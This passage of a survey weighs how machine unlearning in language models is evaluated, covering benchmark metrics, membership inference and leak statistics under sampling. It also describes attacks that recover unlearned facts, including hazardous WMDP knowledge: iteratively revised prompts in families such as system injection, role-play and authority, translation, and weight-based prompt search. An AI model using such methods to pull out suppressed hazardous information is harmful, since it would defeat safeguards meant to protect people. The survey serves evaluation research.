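*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. The researchers started with models that had not been trained on these texts, each with about 7 billion weights, and fine-tuned versions with and without the forget set.

MUSE has six criteria. The owner of a text wants the model not to continue passages from it word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that the text was in the training data. The company that runs the model wants it to keep its other knowledge, even when the forget set is large or removal requests come one after another. MUSE tests word-for-word memory by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the real one. It tests knowledge by comparing the model's answers to questions with the correct answers. Both scores use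 ROUGE, on a scale from 0 to 100.

To check whether the model reveals its training data, they use membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behavior whether a text was in that data. Their version looks at the least probable words in an article. A model that trained on the article usually gives few of its words a very low probability. The researchers compare articles from the forget set with similar articles that none of the models has seen. They summarize the result as an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten article looks less predictable to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. At 0.5, the guesser can do no better than chance. The leakage score then compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

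$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_U-\text{AUC}_R}{\text{AUC}_R}.$$

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47. The original model's AUC is almost zero because it predicts the articles it trained on more easily than nearly all the unseen ones. Its leakage score is therefore about −100 percent. Unlearning should move the score to zero. But if unlearning makes the forgotten articles much less predictable than unseen ones, the AUC may rise to 0.98 and the score to about +109 percent. Someone who has one of the forgotten articles can then tell that the company treated it specially.

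### When a lower score is worse

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. The table gives the news-article results for three of them and for the original and retrained models. The "Who's Harry Potter" method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then steers each word choice away from what that copy favors.

| Model | Word-for-word memory | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Leakage score (%) | Knowledge of retained articles |
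|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it was never trained on, because it can guess part of an answer and even a wrong answer may share words with the correct one. Gradient ascent lowers this score to 0, which is what a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would get. Who's Harry Potter scores 21.2, which is closer to the retrained model's score. Gradient ascent also lowers the score for knowledge of the retained articles to 0, so the model is useless.

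Its leakage score of 5.2 is nevertheless the best of the eight methods on these articles, presumably because the ruined model predicts every article about equally badly. Who's Harry Potter has almost the same word-for-word score as the retrained model, but its leakage score shows that someone could distinguish the forgotten articles from unseen ones almost without error. A company could make either method look close to perfect by reporting only that method's best result.

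Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should behave like a model retrained without the data on any measure. But Yoon and colleagues point out that MUSE treats lower memory and knowledge scores as better, without comparing the distribution of the unlearned model's answers with that of the retrained model's. The distance from the retrained model's score would be a better guide, though two models can have the same average score and still retain different information.

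The models also did poorly on the company's other two criteria. Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens and, in a separate test, split the larger set into four requests and handled them one after another. In both tests, the models lost more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

### RWKU and WMDP have no retrained model

RWKU tests models on facts about 200 public figures, such as Stephen King. *OpenUnlearning*, a collection of testing tools by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), includes WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RWKU and WMDP both cover information that models learned in their original training. Making a comparison model would require repeating that training without the relevant pages, and it may not be possible to find them all.

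This makes the benchmarks more realistic in one respect, because nobody planted the facts for the test. RWKU also uses many kinds of prompt, including fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and attempts to trick the model into answering. But there is no retrained model to compare scores with. If a model answers 30 percent of the questions about Stephen King correctly after unlearning, nobody knows whether that is too high or too low, because a model never trained on the data might also answer some correctly. Yoon and colleagues conclude that RWKU measures how well suppression withstands different prompts, and that WMDP measures whether a method suppresses a capability.

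This may be the right thing to measure for hazardous knowledge, where outputs are nearly all that matters. But a lower score is better only down to 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing among four options. A model that scored 5 percent would be avoiding the correct options, which requires some way to recognize them, and a user could improve their own guesses by ruling out its answers. A score of 25 percent is more reassuring, but it applies only to these questions in this format.

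### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested whether common metrics can distinguish models that have learned specific information from models that haven't. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in 60 different ways. Thirty of the resulting models had learned the facts about the 20 authors in TOFU's largest forget set, from the original answers, paraphrases or biographies. The other thirty had not learned these facts. Some were trained only on the remaining authors, some on the same questions with wrong answers, and some on biographies of real celebrities. This variety makes it harder for a metric to separate the two groups by style.

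Faithfulness here is the probability that a metric gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with the facts than to a randomly chosen model without them. A useless metric has a faithfulness of 0.5 and a perfect one has a faithfulness of 1.

They also took about 400 models that had gone through one of eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept the models that still worked well and whose scores suggested that they had forgotten the facts. They then stored these models' weights at lower precision, which teaches a model nothing, so its knowledge score should not rise. Separately, they trained the models briefly on the forget set, after which the score should rise no faster than the retrained model's. They rated each metric on both tests, with 1 as the best result.

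| Metric | Faithfulness | Lower precision | Further training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (MUSE's version) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength performed best of the twelve metrics. It is the largest share of the correct answer that the model can complete exactly when given the tokens before it. If the model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.7. Exact memorization is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct answer up to each one. ROUGE was worse at distinguishing the models, partly because an answer can match the wording of the correct one but get the fact wrong.

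The truth ratio separated the two groups of models best, but did poorly after further training. Many models whose truth ratios suggested that they had forgotten the facts relearned them much faster than the retrained model learned them. Membership inference had a different weakness, because storing a model's weights at lower precision could make its score look like that of a model with the facts.

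The faithfulness scores are probably too high, as a catch rate measured on the original model would be, because none of the 60 models had gone through unlearning. The second set of tests only partly makes up for this, because it shows how stable a metric is but doesn't establish which unlearned models still hold the facts. The results also don't validate forget quality, because Dorna and colleagues define the truth ratio the other way round, as the correct answer's share of the combined probability of a correct and a wrong answer, and did not test the Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison. Extraction strength and exact memorization also require the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

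Dorna and colleagues then used the best metrics to rank eight unlearning methods, and the order depended heavily on whether they included privacy. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, came first in the ranking by forgetting and general usefulness. It scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting, while the retrained model scored 0.31. When they added a privacy score based on similarity to the retrained model, gradient difference came last, with 0.003 for privacy. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, came first in this second ranking. It scored 0.32 for forgetting, almost the same as the retrained model.

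Few companies could repeat the second ranking, because its privacy score needs a retrained model. For the same reason, Dorna and colleagues left privacy out when they chose the settings for each method. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers have used TOFU without its retrained model, checking only whether the unlearned model still produced the answers. Used this way, TOFU no longer tests whether the unlearned model is equivalent to the retrained one.

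### Detecting that unlearning took place

A high leakage score already suggests that someone has tampered with a model. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to tell whether a response came from a model before or after it unlearned WMDP questions. They report over 90 percent accuracy even on unrelated prompts, including questions from a general exam for language models. They also found unlearning easier to detect in larger models.

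The accuracy depends on the data the classifier is given. Chen and colleagues found that on unrelated prompts the traces were clearest in the internal state from which the model computes its token scores, which a chat user never sees. According to Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study, RMU could be detected from the text of answers to unrelated exam questions with 96 percent accuracy for Yi-34B but only 54 percent for the much smaller Zephyr-7B, where guessing would give 50. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* lists 77 and 79 percent for two models of intermediate size. NPO changes a model's writing more, and Papernotes reports 99 to 100 percent accuracy for detecting it from Zephyr-7B's text.

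The classifier was trained on responses from both the original and the unlearned version of a model, to prompts related and unrelated to the unlearned information. When it was trained only on responses to hazardous questions, its accuracy on responses to unrelated exam questions fell from 79 to 52 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. People outside the company that developed a model usually have only the released version, so they would have to use a classifier trained on other models, which might not work on the released one.

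Finding out what a model has unlearned is harder than finding out that it has unlearned something. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) studied 258 unlearned models and identified forgotten examples with up to 99 percent accuracy, but reaching that accuracy requires access to the weights. In most experiments in the manuscript version, *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), a model unlearned a single question and answer. An attacker then had to pick the forgotten question out of five, so a random guess would be right 20 percent of the time.

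When GPT-4 judged from the model's answers alone, it picked the right question 22.5 percent of the time. Methods that used word probabilities did so 15 to 23 percent of the time. With about a hundred models tested, these results are barely distinguishable from luck. The successful attack picked the right question 99 percent of the time by computing how strongly further training on each question would change different weights. The researchers had made the unlearning changes in a small set of added weights, and the attack compared the effect on these with the effect on the rest. A simpler version without this comparison was right 35 to 41 percent of the time.

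Both studies provide evidence that a company ran an unlearning procedure. If the detector worked reliably on a company's model, Marsh could use it to catch a company that had done nothing. It would not show whether the procedure removed her birthplace. Refusal training can leave a trace while the weights still encode "Tartu", and gradient ascent can leave one after destroying the fact along with much else. If a trace is about as likely when the fact remains as when it is gone, finding one barely changes the odds that the model retains the fact.

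A trace counts against equivalence, because nobody ran an unlearning procedure on the retrained model. It can also harm the person who asked for deletion. If outsiders can tell that a model has unlearned something about Marsh, they learn that the company once had data about her and where to start looking. A company that retrained its model without her biography would leave no such trace, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the company ignored her request.

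## Experiments that ask for the same fact in other words

Each question in a benchmark has one wording, but someone who wants Marsh's birthplace may ask for her home town, ask in Estonian, or ask the model to finish a sentence about her. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, define an access path as any change of wording, interaction or recovery procedure that may reach the same information. Common unlearning methods train the model on particular sentences, and their effect may not extend to sentences that look different.

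### Early tests with reworded questions

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, proposed tests of whether unlearning holds up, including translating the questions. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, adapted some of these tests for two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, which had unlearned either biology in general or the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. They translated the multiple-choice questions, rewrote them in other styles, or preceded them with five answered questions on another subject.

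Unlearning by a form of gradient ascent seems mainly to have stopped Llama 3 8B from answering the WMDP cybersecurity questions, and translating them into Farsi partly undid that. The model got 1.0 percent of the questions right in English and 17.8 percent in Farsi, a reported rise of 1,750 percent. Both scores are below the 25 percent expected from random guessing because the model gave no answer to most questions, which counted as wrong. When it did answer, it was right 51 percent of the time in English and 47 percent in Farsi, about as often as the original model. These figures imply that it answered about 2 percent of the questions in English and 38 percent in Farsi, though these may have been the easier ones.

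A large rise in accuracy can also be weak evidence that a model still has the information. After RMU, the same model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 10.8 to 21.3 percent when five elementary mathematics questions came first, because the model gave answers more often. About 30 percent of the answers it gave were right in both cases, only slightly more than guessing would produce.

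### The Microsoft study

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary TOFU scores with the results of deliberate attempts to get the answers. They taught Llama 3.2 3B about all 200 of TOFU's invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods to it. Four of them, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, change the model's weights. AltPO makes the correct answer less probable and plausible alternatives more probable. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, leave the weights unchanged. SPUL puts a learned set of numbers in front of each question, and ICUL adds example questions and answers, including a wrong answer to the question at hand.

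On the two-author task, forget quality, the p-value from TOFU's comparison with a retrained model, was 0.999 for SimNPO, 0.919 for both NPO and AltPO, 0.765 for RMU, 0.405 for ICUL and 0.266 for SPUL. With 20 authors to forget, SPUL and ICUL fell to about 0.001 and 0.006, which Gupta and colleagues describe as a collapse. However, SPUL's scores correspond to a largest gap between its truth ratios and the retrained model's that shrank from about 0.22 on the small task to 0.14 on the large one. Its forget quality fell because the large task compares 400 answers instead of 40, so the test can detect a smaller gap. The researchers left both methods out of the attacks because of these scores, so how well they would have resisted is unknown.

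A second language model wrote attack prompts from eight families for each of the 40 questions about the two authors the first model was meant to forget. Some prompts gave the first model a role to play, for example, and others claimed authority or asked it to complete a text. When an attempt failed, the attacking model revised the prompt and tried again. A third model, the judge, compared each response with the correct answer and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The table gives the percentage of questions whose answers leaked in each family.

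| Prompt family | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System injection | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Direct | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
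| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

The four models gave 1,280 responses in total. The three models with a forget quality above 0.91 leaked in 72.8 to 75.3 percent of their responses, and RMU, which had a lower forget quality, leaked in 84.3 percent. The paper reports 87.5 percent for "the unprotected base model", presumably the one that had learned about all the authors and unlearned none of them. By these figures, unlearning reduced leaks by about 3 to 15 percentage points.

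The model leaked the information in response to about 80 percent of the direct prompts, although the published example does little more than add a request for a full answer to the original question. Either a slight change of wording is enough to undo the unlearning, or the unchanged questions would have produced leaks nearly as often. The study doesn't report the judge's results for unchanged questions, so it doesn't show how much the rewording contributed.

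### What the judge counted as a leak

One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on seven. The sample was small and chosen for variety, so it can't give a reliable error rate.

Four of the ten responses revealed nothing correct, and the judge counted two of these as leaks. SimNPO's model said one author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. This response scored 0.739, higher than three responses that reproduced the correct answer word for word. Another response wrongly said an author had written guides to computer programming and scored 0.189, just below the threshold. A statement that the model had no details about the person scored 0.150. A response that gave a correct fact about an author's identity scored only 0.190, so it was not counted as a leak.

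Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording, and found a correlation of 0.924, where 1 would be perfect. This is weak support for the judge because ROUGE has a similar fault. The wrong answer about the parents shares many words with the right one because both have the same sentence structure.

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counted one harmless response in five as a leak, and its mistakes were independent, five harmless responses would produce at least one false leak 67 percent of the time. The measured leak rate also depends on how high a response must score to count as a leak. In *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), whose procedure the Microsoft study follows, even scores around 0.80 did not count. With that judge, unlearned versions of a smaller model leaked on less than 5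 percent of plain TOFU questions and on 8 to 60 percent under attack.

Some correct answers could also have been guesses. In the paper's main example of a leak, the model said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti". Another audited question asked for the same author's gender, which a model could infer from his first name. A third asked how an author's LGBTQ+ identity had influenced his work, and much of the response that counted as a leak elaborated on what the question had already said.

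The researchers used a retrained model to calculate forget quality, but report no attacks on it. Attacking it in the same way would have shown how many leaks come from guesses, hints in the prompts and errors by the judge. Without that figure, those leaks can't be separated from the ones caused by retained knowledge, so it is impossible to say how much the unlearning achieved. For example, NPO lowered the leak rate from 87.5 to 72.8 percent. That is 19 percent of the way to the retrained model's rate if that rate is 10 percent, but 84 percent of the way if it is 70 percent.

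The study still shows that some information survived. One response from NPO's model stated that an author's father had artistic skills and his mother had sociological expertise, and described their effect on his writing in the exact words of the training data. The prompt contained none of this. Two responses from AltPO's model repeated whole sentences of the correct answers. Guessing does not plausibly explain these responses.

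Guessing is also unlikely to explain most of the other leaks. If it did, every model should have leaked answers to the same questions. But when the researchers matched the leakage scores by question and prompt family, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. These low correlations suggest that different unlearning methods left different facts recoverable, although random errors by the judge would also lower the correlations.

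The word-for-word leaks also suggest how a model can have a high forget quality and still reveal so much. The truth ratio tests only a paraphrase of the correct answer, so a model could give that paraphrase no more probability than the retrained model does and still reproduce the original sentence when a prompt keeps it on the subject.

### Attackers with different access

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) attacked models that had unlearned WMDP questions. They tested five unlearning methods on two models. Two of their attacks need only a conversation with the model. A third uses the model's weights to search for text that makes the right answer more likely when placed before the question. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The last column covers 100 safe questions on closely related biology, which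 the model should still be able to answer.

| Model | Direct question | Better of the two chat attacks | Attack using the weights | Related safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1 | – | – | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 25.7 | 28.1 | 26 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 25.3 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 24.7 | 60.1 | 29 |

RMU and SimNPO appear equally effective when tested with direct questions. The attack using the weights recovers most of the original accuracy from SimNPO and almost none from RMU. Neither chat attack raises accuracy much above the 25 percent expected from guessing. SimNPO could be adequate against these two attacks if the company offers the model only through a chat window. If it publishes the weights, anyone can search for a prompt that works and share it.

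After RMU, this model did no better than chance on the related safe questions, and its accuracy on a general exam fell from 60 to 40 percent. It may have resisted the attack because it could hardly answer any question about biology. RMU did less damage to the other model, Zephyr-7B, which still answered 47 percent of the safe questions correctly. The strongest attack raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous questions only from 32 to 36 percent.

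Chat attacks sometimes worked. ELM, a method that trains a model to write about the subject as a novice would, reduced Zephyr's accuracy to 27 percent. A conversation over several turns raised it to 54 percent, more than the attack using the weights did. Putting answered general biology questions before the test question raised it to 56 percent. For the other four methods, adding answered questions rarely helped and often lowered accuracy. Doshi and Stickland, by contrast, found such examples among the most effective prompts, but their models had often failed to answer at all, so a prompt could raise accuracy by getting them to choose an option. The models that Diamant and colleagues tested were mostly at or above chance already.

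RMU resisted best on Llama 3 8B but leaked most in the Microsoft study, which tested different facts on a smaller model. RMU also had the lowest forget quality of the four methods in that study, so the researchers may have applied it less thoroughly. A ranking from one experiment may therefore not hold for another model.

Diamant and colleagues argue that no method should be able to recover information a model has truly unlearned. That standard is too strict if the method can supply the answer itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues found this problem in some published tests, as they report in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. Diamant and colleagues also encountered it, and dropped one automated attack because its prompts kept giving the model clues.

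### The same question in another language

Translation changes almost every word of a question while keeping its meaning. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in the Latin alphabet. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples of each and accepted 93 to 99 percent.

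The study's main unlearning method, UNLEARN, tries to find the directions in the weights that encode the forget set, separates them from directions used for related knowledge, and subtracts what is left. Lizzo and Heck's main evidence that unlearning may work when a fact is requested one way and fail when it is requested another way comes from an attempt to make Llama 3 8B forget 20 authors. After unlearning in English, the model met their threshold, a forget quality above 0.1, in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but not in Hindi written in Devanagari script.

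The table also gives the largest gap between the model's truth ratios and the retrained model's, estimated from the published p-values for 400 answers. The last column shows how much of its other ability the model lost in each language.

| Language of the questions | Forget quality | Largest gap before unlearning | Largest gap afterwards | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 3% |
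| Italian | 0.249 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 15% |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 14% |
| Romanized Hindi | 0.174 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 22% |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 31% |

The model failed in Hindi, although unlearning in English closed about two thirds of the gap there. It passed in romanized Hindi and failed in Hindi script, but the two results differ by only 0.02, or about 8 answers in 400. The Hindi result also does not show that the model would tell a Hindi speaker anything about the authors. The model had lost almost a third of its usefulness in Hindi, so some of the remaining gap could be damage.

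After unlearning in Hindi, the model passed the test in Hindi but failed it in every other language. In Italian, its forget quality was about one in a million, which corresponds to a gap of 0.19. A company that receives a request in a language the model handles less well should therefore test in other languages too. Unlearning the facts in all but one language at once gave better results in the omitted language than unlearning them in a single language.

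Lizzo and Heck think that a model stores a fact partly in a form that all languages share and partly in forms specific to each language. The model forgot in every language when they removed the directions in the weights that the languages had in common, but mainly in one language when they removed what was specific to it. If a model stores Marsh's birthplace this way, the languages in which it forgets the birthplace depend on which of these parts the unlearning affects.

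### Why translation revealed so little in the Microsoft study

Gupta and colleagues also translated their 40 questions into seven languages. This time they used no attacks and counted a response as a leak if its ROUGE score was above 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95 percent) were leaks. The rate was 10 percent in German, 5 percent in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Translation therefore looks nearly harmless in this study, although it looks like a serious weakness in the work of Lizzo and Heck.

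The two studies used different models, unlearning methods and measures. Lizzo and Heck compared probabilities, which can differ from the retrained model's even if the unlearned model never writes the answer. Gupta and colleagues measured the word overlap between the model's responses and reference answers. If those references were in English, a correct answer in Hindi script would have shared hardly any words with them. The number of questions also affects the result. With 400 answers, a gap of 0.10 made Llama 3 fail in Hindi, but with 40 the same gap would have given a forget quality of 0.99.

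The models may also have differed from the start in how well they could answer in the other languages. Before unlearning, Lizzo and Heck's model differed from the retrained model about as much in Hindi as in English, so it had apparently learned the facts in both. Gupta and colleagues trained their model in English and do not say how well it answered translated questions before unlearning.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, did measure this, with another translated version of TOFU and the model Qwen2.5-7B. A separate model checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. After training on the authors in English and before any unlearning, Qwen scored 93 out of 100 on the English questions about the authors it would later have to forget, but only 11 in German, 14 in Chinese, 15 in Russian and 10 in Turkish. A low score in these languages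 after unlearning would therefore have been little evidence that the unlearning had worked in them.

The model could often find the fact from a translated question but could not express it in that language. When Xiang and colleagues asked in German but told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points, and the same change raised it by 27 to 30 points for the other three languages. A test that translates the question and expects a translated answer can miss such knowledge, and the test behind the 2.95 percent in the Microsoft study could have missed it too.

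Unlearning in one language can also weaken a model's answers in another, even when the model could barely answer in the first. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the facts in Turkish, after which it scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English. Training it to refuse the English questions lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, to 44, so a company that tested only in English would have missed much of what the model could still say.

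These differences could explain the low leakage in the Microsoft study, but nobody has applied both measures to the same unlearned model. The results for NPO are harder to reconcile. On the 20-author task in English, Gupta and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.942 for NPO, while Lizzo and Heck report 0.029 and a loss of almost two thirds of the model's utility. The difference in models or in training settings may explain the gap, but neither study tests which one does.

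### Three levels of test

Lizzo and Heck distinguish behavioral forgetting, which means that a model appears to forget on a given set of questions, from inaccessibility, which means that nobody can recover the information by any of a stated range of methods. They propose three levels of test, each more demanding than the one before:

- *In-distribution forgetting* uses the benchmark's own questions. Most published results stop here.
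- *Access-path generalization* uses changes that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases, translations and other alphabets.
- *Adversarial recoverability* uses prompts built to extract the information, or further training of the model.

In practice, these levels are hard to separate. The direct prompts in the Microsoft study barely change the question, which would put them at the second level, but a program kept revising them until one worked. On average, the models also leaked exactly as often on direct prompts as on role-play prompts, which look much more like attacks. A model's result on one kind of second-level prompt is also a poor guide to its result on another. The four models that leaked on 77.5 to 82.5 percent of direct prompts leaked on about 3 percent of translated questions, though the two rates were measured differently.

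Lizzo and Heck consider the objection that a fixed set of questions is good enough when wider testing would take too many resources. Gupta and colleagues faced this limit and attacked only the models made to forget two authors, because generating and judging prompts for the larger tasks would have taken too much computation. A fixed set also lets researchers test every method with the same questions, whereas the result of an attack depends on the attacker's skill and persistence.

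They reply that a fixed set supports only the narrower claim that the model passed that benchmark. If the information comes back through even one access path, it is not inaccessible. This logic is sound, but their own failure in Hindi is a weak example of it because it may partly reflect damage to the model. The sentences that the NPO and AltPO models repeated word for word in the Microsoft study are better evidence.

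The narrower claim can still be useful if the company states it exactly. Lizzo and Heck recommend that developers report which access paths they have tested. The company could write that its model did not name Marsh's birthplace when asked 40 listed questions in English and Estonian, and that the company had tried no attacks. Marsh could then judge whether those are the questions people are likely to ask about her.

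## Experiments that ask the same question many times

Suppose the company asks its 40 questions once each and the model never names Tartu. Marsh then types one of those questions, word for word, and the model answers "Tartu". The company may still have reported its test honestly, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

### Greedy and sampled answers

Greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable next token, so a question gets the same answer every time and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. Chat services usually draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, which makes the text more varied.

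Suppose that after the words "Ilona Marsh was born in", the unlearned model gives "Tallinn" a probability of 60 percent and "Tartu", the answer it was meant to unlearn, 5 percent. Under greedy decoding it always outputs "Tallinn", and the company records a pass. When the service samples, one user in 20 sees "Tartu". If 20 people ask, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them sees it.

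The operator can change these odds with two settings, temperature and top-p. The temperature divides each token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 favors the more likely tokens. At 0.5, the odds of "Tallinn" against "Tartu" rise from 12:1 to 144:1, and near zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least $p$. At a top-p of 0.2 and a temperature of 1, only "Tallinn" is kept, so the model never outputs "Tartu".

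Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example of memorized text that greedy decoding can miss in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They prompted Pythia 12B, a model that had not undergone unlearning, with the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the output did not return to the original text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step reproduced all 50 remaining tokens 16.2 percent of the time.

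If a model gives a certain output with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A tester who can see the token probabilities can calculate $p$ for an exact wording in one pass through the text, by multiplying those probabilities. But a fact such as a birthplace can be stated in many different sentences, so the tester has to sample answers and judge each one.

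### Estimating the risk from a few leaks

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how bad the worst of several answers is likely to be. They give each sampled answer a score $S$ from 0 (no leak) to 1 (a complete leak) and define

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big],$$

the expected highest score among $k$ independent answers. Asking $k$ times and taking the highest score would give the right result on average, but with a lot of random variation. They therefore collect a larger number of answers, $n$, and average the highest score over every possible group of $k$ of them. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest and $s_{(0)}=0$, this average is

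$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_{(j)}-s_{(j-1)}\big)\left(1-\frac{\binom{j-1}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right).$$

If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of the $n$ answers leak, the formula becomes

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of groups that contain no leak. Suppose the company asks for Marsh's birthplace 200 times and the model names Tartu twice. For groups of 64, both leaks must fall among the 136 answers left out, so the estimate is

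$$1-\frac{136\times135}{200\times199}\approx0.54.$$

Leaks in 2 of 200 answers, or 1 percent, thus give an estimated chance of about 54 percent of at least one leak in 64 answers. This estimate is rough for a single question. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true leak rate runs from 0.12 to 3.6 percent per answer, which puts the chance for 64 answers between 7 and 90 percent. Averaging over a benchmark reduces this uncertainty.

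### What 200 silent answers allow

If none of the 200 answers leaks, the estimate is zero for every $k$, but the true rate need not be. A model that leaks in a share $p$ of its answers stays silent 200 times in a row with probability $(1-p)^{200}$. The largest $p$ for which this is still at least 5 percent is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx0.015.$$

The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model leaks the birthplace in at most about 1.5 percent of its answers. The true rate may well be zero, but 200 answers without a leak cannot rule out a rate of about 1.5 percent. At that rate, the model would almost certainly reveal the birthplace if 1,000 people asked, since the chance of no leak is about three in ten million. To show with the same confidence that the risk of a leak in 1,000 answers is below 5 percent, the company would need about 58,000 answers without a leak.

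Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn introduced this way of testing unlearning in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024). They sample answers and use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical result, to prove an upper limit on the chance that the next answer leaks. The calculation above is the special case in which no sampled answer leaks. The bound requires no assumption about how the model distributes its probabilities. For graded scores, they prove a looser bound on the chance that an answer scores above a chosen threshold. If none of 1,024 answers leaks or exceeds the threshold, the limit at 99 percent confidence is 0.45 percent for a yes-or-no score and 4.7 percent for a graded one.

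They applied the yes-or-no bound to a version of Llama 2 that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, counting an answer as a leak if it contained a keyword. With greedy decoding, the information appeared to be gone. With sampling, the upper limit on the probability of a leak exceeded 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. At 1,024 answers per question, a limit above 10 percent requires about 80 leaks, so the leaks on these questions were not isolated.

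Each bound applies to one fixed prompt at one temperature and top-p, and it requires that the answers be independent and that the tester recognize every leak. Answers from separate new chats are independent, but answers to a question repeated within one conversation are not, because the earlier answers become part of the input.

The bound also does not cover someone who keeps rewording the question, since each wording has its own leak rate. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes attacks on three versions of an image generator that had unlearned sexual content. The measured success rate depended strongly on how many queries the attacker could make, and it is unclear from the results how much further it might rise.

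### Results on three benchmarks

Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and calculated leak@k for k up to 128. On TOFU, they tested Llama 3.2 1B with the 400 questions about 20 authors. They used a small language model to classify whether each answer implied the correct one, which avoids the high scores that ROUGE gives to wrong answers worded like the correct one.

The table gives the percentage of questions that leaked under greedy decoding, then the expected percentage that leaked at least once in $k$ samples. Temperature and top-p were both 1. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK is another method that changes the weights.

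| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
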